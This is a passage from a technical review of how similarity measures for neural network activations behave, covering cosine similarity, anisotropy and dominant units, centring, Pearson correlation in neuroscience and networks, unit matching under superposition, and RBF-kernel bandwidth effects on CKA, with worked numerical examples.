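When the mean is zero, the formula gives a cosine of 0, and the actual cosines vary randomly around that value. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) derives the size of this variation for vectors with D independent entries centred on zero. The dot product adds up D terms of random sign, so its typical size grows in proportion to √D, while the product of the two norms grows in proportion to D. The cosines therefore have a standard deviation of about 1/√D, which is 0.016 for 4,096 units.

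This assumes that the variance is spread evenly over all directions. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, checked the result on whitened 300-dimensional word vectors. The variance of the cosines between random pairs was 1/310, close to the predicted 1/300. They note that the variance should be larger without whitening, and that its reciprocal then gives an effective number of dimensions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vectors that neighbouring layers of a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions compute for different tokens. The cosines average −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, twice what an even spread would give, so the effective number of dimensions is about 940.

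What a raw cosine of 0.8 indicates thus depends on how the activations are distributed. Between centred vectors with 4,096 evenly varying units, it is about 50 standard deviations above chance, which is overwhelming evidence of similarity. If the common mean is twice as long as the typical deviation from it, two unrelated inputs typically score 0.8, so the value is no evidence of similarity. In a layer where random pairs average 0.99, two inputs that score 0.8 are much less alike than a random pair.

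One remedy is to correct for the baseline, which is the average cosine between unrelated inputs. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports baselines above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. It describes subtracting the baseline for each model and layer, and a normalised version that also divides by one minus the baseline, so that unrelated inputs score about 0 and identical ones score 1. If every vector deviated from the mean by the same amount and at right angles to it, the normalised score would equal the cosine of the centred vectors. In practice the correction is cruder than centring, because it makes the same adjustment to every pair in a layer and so can't change which input is nearest to which.

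### Anisotropy and dominant units

Activation vectors are anisotropic when they, or their variance, are concentrated in a few directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, as the average cosine between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh pointed out that other cosines must be interpreted against this baseline. If random words average 0.99, a word that scores 0.95 with itself across different sentences varies more between sentences than two random words differ from each other, even though 0.95 alone would suggest a stable representation.

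Ethayarajh described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that the cone mostly came from a handful of units. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per unit,

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

so they could average each unit's term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a single unit out of 768 supplied at least 99% of the average cosine. The top unit in XLNet's last layer had a mean activation of 180, while the other units averaged about −0.08. They found the same pattern in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with one to three units usually responsible for most of the score.

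A unit that is large but constant raises all the cosines without changing their order much, while one that varies widely can determine which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by removing the unit that contributed most to the cosines and recomputing them. In the second-last layer of BERT, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones, so one unit had largely determined which tokens looked alike. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant units of the last layer to zero hardly changed the models' predictions. Many of these units responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text.

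These models are old, but the problem has not gone away. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models, including the more recent Qwen3 and SmolLM3. They took the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, and measured the average cosine of random pairs and the number of principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance:

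| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT and Qwen3 have the same average cosine for different reasons. In OPT, the vectors share a long common mean but vary around it in thousands of directions. In Qwen3, almost all the variation also lies in two directions. The average cosine doesn't distinguish these cases because, as *IsoScore* (2021) argues, it depends heavily on the mean vector, regardless of how the points are spread around it.

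The two dominant directions can also lack the information a researcher is looking for. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise the language of a text from Qwen3's activations. Across many consecutive layers, the classifiers did no better than chance when given only the top components, but were 96–99% accurate when given all the other components. This is a problem for measuring similarity, but it doesn't seem to hurt the models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the most anisotropic models in the group, and also the best at applying skills learnt from English training data to other languages.

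Cosine similarity also depends on which vectors the researcher extracts. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studies Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running memory from token to token. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, from cats to quantum mechanics, the final memory states had an average cosine of 0.9999. The average was 0.453 for vectors made by averaging the same model's outputs over each sentence's tokens. The difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 is larger than it looks, because 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees and 0.9999 to less than 1 degree.

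### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to centre over inputs, which removes the common mean. Pearson correlation centres over units instead, so it does not generally remove that mean. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) applies centring over inputs to centroids, the averages of clusters of activation vectors. This reduced the average cosine between centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia-160m, a small language model, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in DinoV2, an image model.

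Centring guarantees an average cosine near zero, so such an average doesn't show that the vectors point evenly in all directions. Centred vectors add up to zero, and the squared norm of that sum contains every pairwise dot product. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) uses this to prove that K centred vectors of equal norm always have an average cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1), which is −0.001 for a thousand vectors. Because of this proof, evidence from an earlier report by the same authors was withdrawn.

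Centring can affect a study's conclusions. Earlier work had placed C-like languages or Go at the centre of how models represent code. Diera and colleagues centred the activations and compared only programs of similar length, and found no single central language. English problem descriptions were closest to scripting languages such as Python and Ruby. Both controls were needed because program length alone was a serious confounder. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between program length and a language's similarity to English reached 0.96 in absolute value. The change in findings therefore can't be credited to centring alone.

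In other cases centring makes almost no difference. Holmström and colleagues computed a score based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine came from other languages. Centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average across the 21 models. The individual neighbours may have changed more than the score did, since swapping one French neighbour for another leaves the mix of languages the same.

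Centring leaves the variance of each unit as it was, so a unit that varies widely still dominates. Standardising deals with this by also dividing each unit by its standard deviation over the inputs. Another option is to centre and then remove the top principal components, which also works when the dominant direction is spread over several units. Timkey and van Schijndel compared these methods by how well the resulting cosines matched human ratings of word similarity:

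- Subtracting the mean helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant units vary most.
- Standardising was the most reliable, and improved the match everywhere except in the early layers of BERT.
- Removing the mean and the top seven components generally helped, but the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched the ratings poorly.
- Replacing each activation by its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than the other methods.

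After the corrections, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. The late layers still held general information about word meaning, but a few units had obscured it, so earlier researchers concluded that it was lost.

Removing components can also discard useful information. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested removal while comparing nineteen text encoders. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one unit and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. For the nine encoders with the most concentrated variance, removing the top ten components raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect. For the other ten encoders, removing the top components lowered the correlation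 by 0.014 because those components carried useful information. It therefore makes sense to check how concentrated the variance is before removing anything. Standardising has a similar risk, since it gives a unit that barely varies, and may carry only noise, the same weight as every other unit.

### When training leaves the angles open

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raised the separate problem that training may not determine the cosines at all. They studied a simple recommender system. Its data are a table X that records which items, such as films, each user has watched, with one row per user and one column per item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, each with one row per item and k columns, so that XABᵀ approximates X. Each row of B is an item's vector, and each row of XA is a user's vector. The model predicts a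 user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

To stop such a model from fitting noise, the training objective includes a penalty on large values, known as regularisation. Steck and colleagues compared two common versions, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

Product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

With the product penalty, A and B appear in the objective only as the product ABᵀ. Multiplying a column of A by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of B by the same number leaves that product unchanged. In matrix form, A becomes AD and B becomes BD⁻¹, where D is any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal. The choice of D doesn't affect the predictions or the objective, but it can change the angles between the item vectors.

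For example, two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, and a user with vector (3, 6) has predicted scores of 9 and −3 for them. If we triple the first entry of both items and divide the user's first entry by three, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (1, 6). The scores are still 9 and −3, but the cosine between the items is 0.8. Rescaling the second entry of the original vectors in the same way instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

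Steck and colleagues show that if the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Another choice of D gives very different cosines for the same model.

Separate penalties remove this freedom, because stretching B now changes the penalty. The solution is then unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and compared the item cosines using plots, without a numerical score. The cosines looked very different under three choices of D, and different again with separate penalties.

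### How far the argument reaches

The product penalty resembles dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, while the separate penalties resemble weight decay, which penalises large weights. Deep networks often combine such methods and may apply them differently in each layer. Steck and colleagues therefore expected cosines in deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they analysed only linear models.

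Cain applied the argument to hidden layers. A counterpart to the handwritten-digit experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and a small convolutional network. In that experiment, the transformation changed the cosines by only 0.05 on average, but the overlap in nearest neighbours was again 0.72.

However, Cain applied these transformations by hand. The experiments show that networks with the same predictions can have different cosines, but they don't show that training produces such a range of networks. Weight decay discourages extreme rescalings, much as the separate penalties do. The possible transformations also depend on the architecture. If a layer ends in a ReLU, the weights before it can absorb a positive rescaling of each unit but not an arbitrary mixing of units. Rescaling is enough for the argument because D is diagonal. The main activation vectors of a language model can be rescaled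 less freely, because the normalisation step divides by a number computed from all the units, so stretching some units more than others would change what later layers receive.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem, not the cosine. Requiring the item vectors to have length 1 throughout training rules out most choices of D, because they would change those lengths. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, since their directions already depend on D. Image-text models such as CLIP avoid the problem by normalising before they compute the training loss.

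Bouhsine claims to prove that only the identity D satisfies this constraint, but the proof fails when a stretch along one axis offsets a squeeze along another, as can happen with the two items above. Scaled to length 1, they are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Multiplying the first entries by 1.225 and the second entries by 0.707 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. When many items point in varied directions, generally no such rescaling keeps every length at 1, so the reply is sound for realistic models.

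It covers only the vectors that the training objective normalises, which are usually a network's final outputs. Bouhsine accepts that the problem is real for deep networks with several kinds of regularisation on each layer. Training on cosines also doesn't guarantee an even spread of variance. Parupudi found that E5-Mistral, an encoder trained that way, still had its variance concentrated in a few directions.

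For hidden layers, whitening would cancel any invertible transformation, including D. But when the recommender's item vectors have as many entries as there are items, whitening them makes all the cosines 0, which is useless. Steck and colleagues suggest instead computing cosines from the model's predictions, XABᵀ, which don't depend on D. The equivalent for a hidden layer is to compare the next layer's outputs before any nonlinear step.

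### Cosine between successive layers

Researchers also use cosine similarity to look for layers that could be removed from a language model with little effect. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Because all the layers share the same axes, researchers can directly compare a token's vector before and after a layer, which they could not do with vectors from two separate networks. If the cosine is close to 1, the layer has hardly changed the vector's direction.

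*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes a score of this kind, Block Influence, and cites work in which Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of a model's layers with only a small loss in its ability to predict text. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) extends the comparison to every pair of layers to choose what to remove. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels late layers "idle" if their similarity to the next layer is above 95%.

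These scores depend on the size of the residual stream as well as on what a layer does. Let h be the stream before a layer, f the layer's output, and r = ‖f‖/‖h‖. If f is at right angles to h, so that everything the layer adds is new, then

cos(h, h + f) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

If a layer adds a vector f orthogonal to its input h, the cosine similarity between h and h + f is 0.995 when f is a tenth as long as h, and about 0.95 when f is a third as long. A layer can therefore be classed as idle by cosine similarity even though it adds a substantial vector in a new direction.

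The stream also tends to get longer with depth because each layer adds to it (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025). Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. After n layers the stream has length √n, and the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the next layer is √(n/(n + 1)). Although every layer adds the same amount, the similarity rises from 0.71 after one layer to 0.95 after ten and 0.98 after thirty.

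The rise is partly real, because later layers normalise the stream before reading it, so an addition of fixed length changes what they read less when the stream is long. Layers in the second half also seem to do less. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* cites measurements in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 in which they contributed far less than layers in the first half. It also cites a finding that similarity between neighbouring layers was above 0.99 but dropped substantially without the part carried over by the residual stream. That measure allowed for rotations, unlike plain cosine similarity, but the carried-over part raises both.

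A more direct approach compares the layer's output f with the stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets a cosine near zero as a new feature, a negative one as erasing something already in the stream, and a positive one as strengthening it. Using a similar measure, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that most layers in the first half of the network tended to erase. The result depends on whether f is compared with the stream before or after the layer. The stream after the layer already contains f, so if f is at right angles to the stream before the layer and a third as long, its cosine with the stream after it is 0.32, and an entirely new feature would look like strengthening.

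Dominant units and a common mean can also raise the similarity between layers, because the residual stream carries them forward. A useful control is to compare one text's vector before a layer with a different text's vector after it. If that cosine is 0.97, a score of 0.99 for the same text gives little information about the layer. The decisive test is to remove the layer and measure performance on the tasks that matter, because removing it can greatly weaken one skill while making text prediction only slightly worse on average.

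## Pearson correlation: cosine after removing each vector's mean

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies. Pearson correlation removes part of that dependence by subtracting each activation vector's mean across units before taking the cosine. In the running example, a = (1, 2, 3) and c = (1, 3, 2) have a correlation of 0.5.

The centring means that adding one number to every unit of a vector leaves the score unchanged. The division by the norms means that multiplying the vector by a positive number does too. The numbers can be different for the two vectors:

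r(αx + β**1**, γy + δ**1**) = r(x, y) for any α > 0 and γ > 0

where **1** is the vector whose entries are all 1. For example, multiplying c by 10 and adding 7 to every entry gives (17, 37, 27), which still has a correlation of 0.5 with a.

The mean of a vector's entries measures how far the vector extends along the all-ones direction, (1, 1, …, 1). Centring over units removes that component, so the centred vectors lie in a space with one dimension fewer. In a layer with two units, only one dimension is left, so every correlation is 1, −1 or undefined. In a layer with thousands of units, losing one dimension matters only if much of the activation lies along it.

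After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so every nonzero vector has a positive mean. If each activation is a random draw from a standard normal distribution with negative values set to zero, two unrelated vectors in a wide layer have a cosine of about 1/π, or 0.32, but a Pearson correlation of about 0.

Pearson correlation helps much less when the common part of the vectors is concentrated in a few units, as in the last layer of XLNet. Centring over units removes less than 0.1% of the squared norm of that layer's average vector, so the layer's one very large unit dominates Pearson correlation almost as much as it dominates cosine similarity.

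### Why neuroscientists adopted it

Neuroscientists usually use Pearson correlation to measure how similar two brain states are, as *Measures of Neural Similarity* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2019) points out. Many of these studies use functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue. A whole region can respond more strongly because a picture is brighter or the person is more alert, so researchers studying how the brain represents the picture treat the region's average response as a nuisance, which Pearson correlation removes. Removing it also makes pattern analysis complementary to conventional brain-imaging analyses, which already study that average.

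There is also a less obvious argument for removing the mean, which Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte, in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?*, derive from the way voxels combine neurons. A voxel pools the activity of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. In their model, each voxel records a weighted sum of all the neurons, with weights w drawn independently at random. For two neural activity patterns x and y, the squared difference between the measured patterns, averaged over voxels, is expected to be

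Var(w) ‖x − y‖² + E(w)² (Σx − Σy)²

where E(w) is the average weight, and Σx and Σy are the total activities of all the neurons. The first term is proportional to the true squared distance. The second depends only on the difference in total activity, and it would vanish if the weights averaged zero. But a voxel can't count a neuron's activity negatively, so the average weight is positive and differences in total activity get exaggerated.

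With 10,000 neurons and weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, a difference in overall level is stretched about 173 times as much as an equally large difference that leaves total activation unchanged.

Subtracting each measured pattern's mean over voxels fixes this exactly in expectation. It is equivalent to subtracting the mean over voxels from each neuron's weights. The new weights average zero, so the second term disappears. Real differences in total activity remain in the first term, at the same scale as all other differences. In simulations, about 50 measurement channels were enough for the distances between mean-removed patterns to correlate highly with the true distances.

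Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte use this result to explain an influential finding. An earlier study compared responses to 92 images of objects in monkeys, using electrode recordings from 674 neurons, and in humans, using 2-millimetre voxels. Using Pearson correlation, the study found the same prominent categories in both species. Pearson correlation removes each vector's mean, which helps to explain why the results matched although electrodes and voxels measure very different things.

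However, Pearson correlation also divides each centred pattern by its norm. In the simulations, this made the match with the true distances much worse, for both voxels and single neurons. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte therefore prefer to remove the mean and then compute a distance. Their model is idealised, because neighbouring neurons in a real brain often respond to similar things and a voxel doesn't sample them independently.

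The voxel argument doesn't apply to artificial networks, because researchers can read every unit directly. The closest case in the simulations is a random sample of single neurons, where the raw distances were already accurate and removing the mean made them slightly less accurate.

A better reason to use Pearson correlation on a network is that the network itself removes each vector's mean. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue similarly that if a brain region normalises its inputs, Pearson correlation may describe its computations better than the dot product, whereas Euclidean distance suits a region that compares its inputs with a fixed template. GPT-2's layer normalisation subtracts each activation vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so two vectors with a correlation of 1 become practically identical before the next computation. Llama and Qwen3 models divide by the root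 mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean, which fits cosine similarity better.

### Flat vectors and noisy patterns

If all the entries of a vector are nearly equal, centring removes most of the vector, and tiny differences between the entries determine the correlation. The vectors (5, 5, 5.01) and (5, 5.01, 5) have a cosine similarity above 0.99999 but a Pearson correlation of −0.5. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 5.01 rounds to 5, so both vectors become (5, 5, 5) and the correlation is undefined.

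In brain data the small differences are often measurement noise. Suppose a researcher measures the same pattern twice. If the pattern has variance s² across voxels and each measurement adds independent noise with variance n², the expected correlation is about

s² / (s² + n²)

The correlation is 0.5 when the pattern and the noise are equally strong, and 0.01 when the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the pattern. Two pictures that barely affect a region can therefore have a correlation distance (1 − r) close to 1, even though no later stage of processing could distinguish them. The Euclidean distance between two weak patterns is small compared with the distances between strong ones.

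Neuroscientists have also tested how reproducible the scores are. One standard test, shown in workshop slides from the MRC CBU (2014), a brain research institute in Cambridge, is to split the data in half, compute a dissimilarity matrix from each half and correlate the two matrices. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) uses simulations and four functional MRI datasets to compare Pearson correlation distance, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance, and the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell two patterns apart. Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after rescaling the space so that the noise is equally strong in all directions. The continuous measures, including Pearson correlation, were substantially more reliable than classifier accuracy, and correcting for noise shared between voxels improved all of them.

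The study nevertheless recommends a crossvalidated Mahalanobis distance over correlation distance. Crossvalidation here means multiplying differences from separate scanner runs. In its simplest form, with x₁ and y₁ from one run and x₂ and y₂ from another, the squared distance is

(x₁ − y₁)·(x₂ − y₂)

If the noise in the two runs is independent, it averages out, so identical patterns have an average distance of zero. Noise alone pushes correlation distance above zero, even when the patterns are identical.

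Most trained networks give the same activations each time they process the same input, so researchers who study them rarely need crossvalidation. Flat vectors are still a problem, so before relying on Pearson correlation, researchers can check whether the activations for some inputs have a much smaller standard deviation across units than the rest.

### Dependence on the baseline

Pearson correlation also depends on what a researcher subtracted from the data beforehand. Suppose a scanner session alternates between two pictures and rest, and the responses to the pictures, measured from the resting level, have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Some analysts subtract each voxel's average over the whole session before comparing patterns. That average depends on how much of the session was rest:

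| Share of the session spent at rest | Correlation after the subtraction |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| 50% | −0.14 |
| 90% | 0.42 |

Without rest periods, the average lies exactly halfway between the two patterns, so subtracting it always leaves them pointing in opposite directions. The length of the rest periods is unrelated to how the brain represents the pictures, yet it can change the sign of the correlation. The Euclidean distance between the two patterns is the same in every row.

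Centring over inputs creates the same problem in a network. In the running example, it lowers the Pearson correlation of a and b from 1 to −0.19, exactly the same as the new correlation of a and c.

Distance still isn't always the right choice. If zero has a clear meaning, such as a resting state, the direction of a response from zero can be informative, and distance mixes that direction with the strength of the response. But if the baseline is arbitrary, the correlations are partly arbitrary too.

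### Rotations and shifts can change the score

Two tables by Klabunde and colleagues conflict on part of the common claim that Pearson correlation is unaffected by any rotation or shift of the activations. Their table of similarity functions marks Pearson correlation as invariant to both orthogonal transformations and translations (shifts). Their table of measures for comparing networks marks RSA as invariant to translations but not to orthogonal transformations, though it notes that this depends on the similarity function. The function they describe for the original RSA is Pearson correlation.

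The three-vector example shows that neither invariance holds. Each row of this table applies one change to all three vectors:

| Change | r(a, b) | r(a, c) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flip the sign of unit 1 | 1 | 0.885 |
| Rotate units 1 and 2 by 90 degrees | 1 | 0.976 |
| Add (5, 0, 0) | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Add (0, 5, 0) | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| Add (5, 5, 5) | 1 | 0.5 |

Flipping the sign of unit 1 turns a into (−1, 2, 3) and c into (−1, 3, 2). Their averages fall from 2 to 1.33, and the centred vectors become (−2.33, 0.67, 1.67) and (−2.33, 1.67, 0.67). Unit 1 goes from moderately to far below average in both vectors, so it contributes much more to their agreement. Adding (5, 0, 0) to the original vectors has the same effect, because it puts unit 1 far above average in both. Adding (0, 5, 0) changes the nearest neighbour of a from b to c.

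Rotating the activations can change their Pearson correlation because centring over units always deletes the component along the all-ones direction. A rotation generally moves a different part of the activations into that direction, so centring then deletes that part instead. The only rotations and reflections that leave the correlation unchanged for every pair of vectors are those that keep the all-ones direction fixed or reverse it, such as reordering the units or flipping all their signs at once. The only shifts that leave it unchanged for every pair add the same number to every unit.

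The mistake about shifts probably comes from confusing two ways of adding a constant. Adding a constant to every entry of an activation vector doesn't change its Pearson correlation with other vectors, even if each vector gets a different constant. A shift adds a constant to each unit's activation that is the same for every input but can differ between units. The MRC CBU slides correctly describe Euclidean distance as invariant to baseline shifts and correlation distance as invariant to differences in scale.

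A rotation can change the Pearson correlation more when a larger share of each vector's squared norm lies along the all-ones direction. That share is 86% for a, which is why the numbers in the table change so much. In a wide layer whose activations average close to zero, the share is tiny and most rotations barely affect the score. Rotation is more likely to change the score in layers after a ReLU. In the earlier example with random activations, unrelated vectors had a Pearson correlation of about 0, but after a random rotation it would be about 0.32, the same as their cosine. RSA would be unaffected if the correlation rose equally for all pairs, but it would change if the rise differed between pairs, which happens when some inputs have a higher average activation than others.

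### Comparing units instead of inputs

Pearson correlation has different invariances when researchers apply it to unit profiles, the columns of the activation matrix. It then subtracts each unit's average over all inputs. Adding the same vector to every activation vector doesn't change the correlations, because it adds a constant to each unit profile. Multiplying each unit profile by its own positive number doesn't change them either. If unit 1 of the example has the profile (1, 2, 1) and a unit in another network has the profile (8, 13, 8), their correlation is 1, since the second profile is five times the first plus 3.

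These invariances are useful because a unit's offset and gain are often arbitrary, so Pearson correlation is the usual choice for matching neurons or learned features between two models. A rotation does change the result, as it should, because it mixes the individual units being matched.

The correlation also depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose two units respond independently to photographs, each with an average activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and both have zero activation for blank images. Their correlation is 0 over the photographs alone. If half the inputs are blank, it rises to 0.67, because both units have higher average activation for photographs than for blanks.

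Matching methods differ in how freely they pair units. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Li and colleagues tried pairing each unit with its best-correlated partner, and also tried a relaxed version in which one unit can correspond to several others. Wu and colleagues required strict one-to-one pairs. If one network has two nearly identical units that respond to dogs and the other has only one, strict matching leaves one of the similar units with a poor partner and lowers the average score.

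Canonical correlation analysis correlates weighted sums of units. It finds the weights in each network that make the two sums correlate as highly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations does not change under shifts or any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that in wide layers the method can find perfect correlations whatever the networks have learned. SVCCA, a variant by Raghu and colleagues, reduces this risk by first discarding directions with little variance, usually keeping enough to cover 99% of the total.

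### When units mix several features

Matching units assumes that units are the right things to match. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) studied networks in superposition, where this assumption fails. A network is in superposition when it encodes more features than it has units, by spreading each feature over many units. In their model, the activation vector is y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features and the matrix A mixes them into m units, with m smaller than n. The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

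They gave two systems identical features but mixed them with independent random matrices. RSA based on dot products and linear CKA should both give a score of about m/(m + n), or roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. With 100 units (m) and 1,000 features (n), that is about 0.09. Simulations matched the prediction closely.

Matching individual units would do no better. In this model, the Pearson correlation between a unit in one system and a unit in the other equals the cosine between their rows of mixing weights. For random weights on 1,000 features, these cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.03. A unit's best match among 100 candidates would typically have a correlation of only about 0.08, even though the two systems encode identical features.

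The information can still be recoverable despite the low scores. If only k of n features are active at a time, their strengths can generally be recovered from roughly k ln(n/k) units, which is about 46 units for 10 active features out of 1,000. The scores can even rank pairs of systems in the wrong order. Some pairs that shared only some of their features scored higher than a pair that shared all of them, because the pair with all features shared had fewer units to represent them.

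Liu and colleagues then tried to recover the features before comparing the systems. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders from different random starts on the same artificial features, keeping only the k largest outputs for each input. They measured similarity as the share of variance in one system that a linear regression on the other could explain. This share fell with the number of units when they compared raw activations, but when they used recovered features from one system, it stayed near 1.0 until there were too few units to recover them. Learned features were also more similar than raw activations in pretrained vision and language models.

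Independent random mixing is a harsh assumption, since networks with similar designs and training may mix their features in similar ways. The autoencoders in the near-perfect result had also learned from the true features, which are unknown for a real network. Linear regression can combine several features to predict one activation, so a high score is possible even when features don't have single counterparts. Pearson correlation between individual features can test for one-to-one matches, but the sparsity that makes the features recoverable also makes their correlations harder to interpret.

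### Rare features

A learned feature may be active on only one input in a thousand, or about ten inputs in a test set of 10,000. If two such features are either on or off, and each is on for ten inputs, each input that activates both adds about 0.1 to their correlation, so chance has a large effect on the result.

A single strong activation can influence the correlation even more. Suppose both features have an activation of 50 on the same input, and each has an activation of 1 on nine other inputs where the other feature is inactive. Their correlation is 0.996, although only one of the 19 inputs that activate either feature activates both.

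The scale is also lopsided for features that are rarely on. If two features are each on for 0.1% of inputs and never for the same one, their correlation is −0.001, so a value just below zero can mean that two features are never on together. Correlation is low when one feature is much broader than the other, even if the broad one is on whenever the narrow one is. If a feature for Dalmatians is on for ten inputs, and a feature for dogs is on for those ten and 990 more, their correlation is only 0.09. A larger autoencoder may split one broad feature into many narrow ones, which would then look almost unrelated to the original under Pearson correlation.

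Searching for the best partner also creates false matches. If a feature is active on exactly one of 10,000 inputs, and we compare it with 100,000 features in another model that are each active on one random input, about ten of them will be active on the same input by chance and have a correlation of 1. Rarer features may not be active in the sample, which leaves their correlation undefined.

To guard against this, researchers can require a minimum number of activations, choose each feature's partner on half of the inputs, and measure the correlation on the other half. A false match based on one shared input will rarely show a high correlation on the second half, which doesn't contain that input. The minimum excludes the rarest features, so researchers should report the share of features that met it alongside the average correlation of the matched pairs.

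## The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

The RBF kernel, exp(−d²/(2σ²)), depends only on the distance d between two vectors, so it stays the same when all the activation vectors are shifted, rotated or reflected together. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation can both change under such a shift. The difficulty with the RBF kernel is that the researcher has to choose the bandwidth σ. When σ is very small, the kernel is close to zero for almost every pair of inputs. When σ is very large, centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives nearly the same result with the RBF kernel as with the dot product.

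The effect of the bandwidth σ is easiest to see when σ is expressed as a multiple of the median distance between the vectors compared.

| Distance between two vectors | σ = 0.2 medians | σ = 1 median | σ = 5 medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 medians | 0.607 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 medians | 0.044 | 0.882 | 0.995 |
| 1 median | 0.000004 | 0.607 | 0.980 |
| 2 medians | practically 0 | 0.135 | 0.923 |

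The RBF kernel defines a soft neighbourhood around each input. Neighbour overlap with k = 10 counts an input's tenth neighbour fully and its eleventh not at all, whereas the RBF score decreases gradually with distance. The neighbourhood also has the same radius everywhere, so an input in a crowded region can have hundreds of neighbours and an isolated one can have none.

The RBF kernel barely distinguishes between distances much larger than σ. Williams (2025) shows this in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis* by converting the RBF score k into a squared distance, 2 − 2k, which rises with the original distance and levels off at 2. With σ set to the median distance, this value is 1.999 for two inputs 4 medians apart and 2.000 for two inputs 8 medians apart. An outlier's scores with other inputs therefore approach 0, rather than growing without limit as they can with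 the dot product.

Rescaling the activations changes the RBF kernel's scores. In the running example with σ² = 14, a and b score 0.607, and a and c score 0.931. Doubling all the activations lowers these scores to 0.135 and 0.751. Doubling σ as well restores the original scores, because the kernel depends only on the ratio d/σ. Changing σ never changes which of two pairs in a representation scores higher, but it changes the gaps between the scores, and CKA depends on those gaps.

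### Very small bandwidths

As σ shrinks, the score between any two different inputs falls towards 0, while each input's score with itself stays at 1. The similarity matrix therefore approaches the identity matrix I, provided that no two inputs have exactly the same activation vector. If K and L are both the identity matrix, centring turns each of them into H, and

CKA(K, L) = tr(HH) / √(tr(HH) · tr(HH)) = 1

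A small enough bandwidth thus gives a CKA close to 1 for any two representations, even if they come from unrelated networks or the researcher shuffles the inputs of one so that the rows no longer match.

The diagonal causes trouble well before this limit. Suppose two unrelated representations of n inputs have RBF matrices in which the scores between different inputs average c, with a standard deviation of s. If those scores vary independently of one another, the CKA expected by chance is roughly

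(1 − c)² / ((1 − c)² + n s²)

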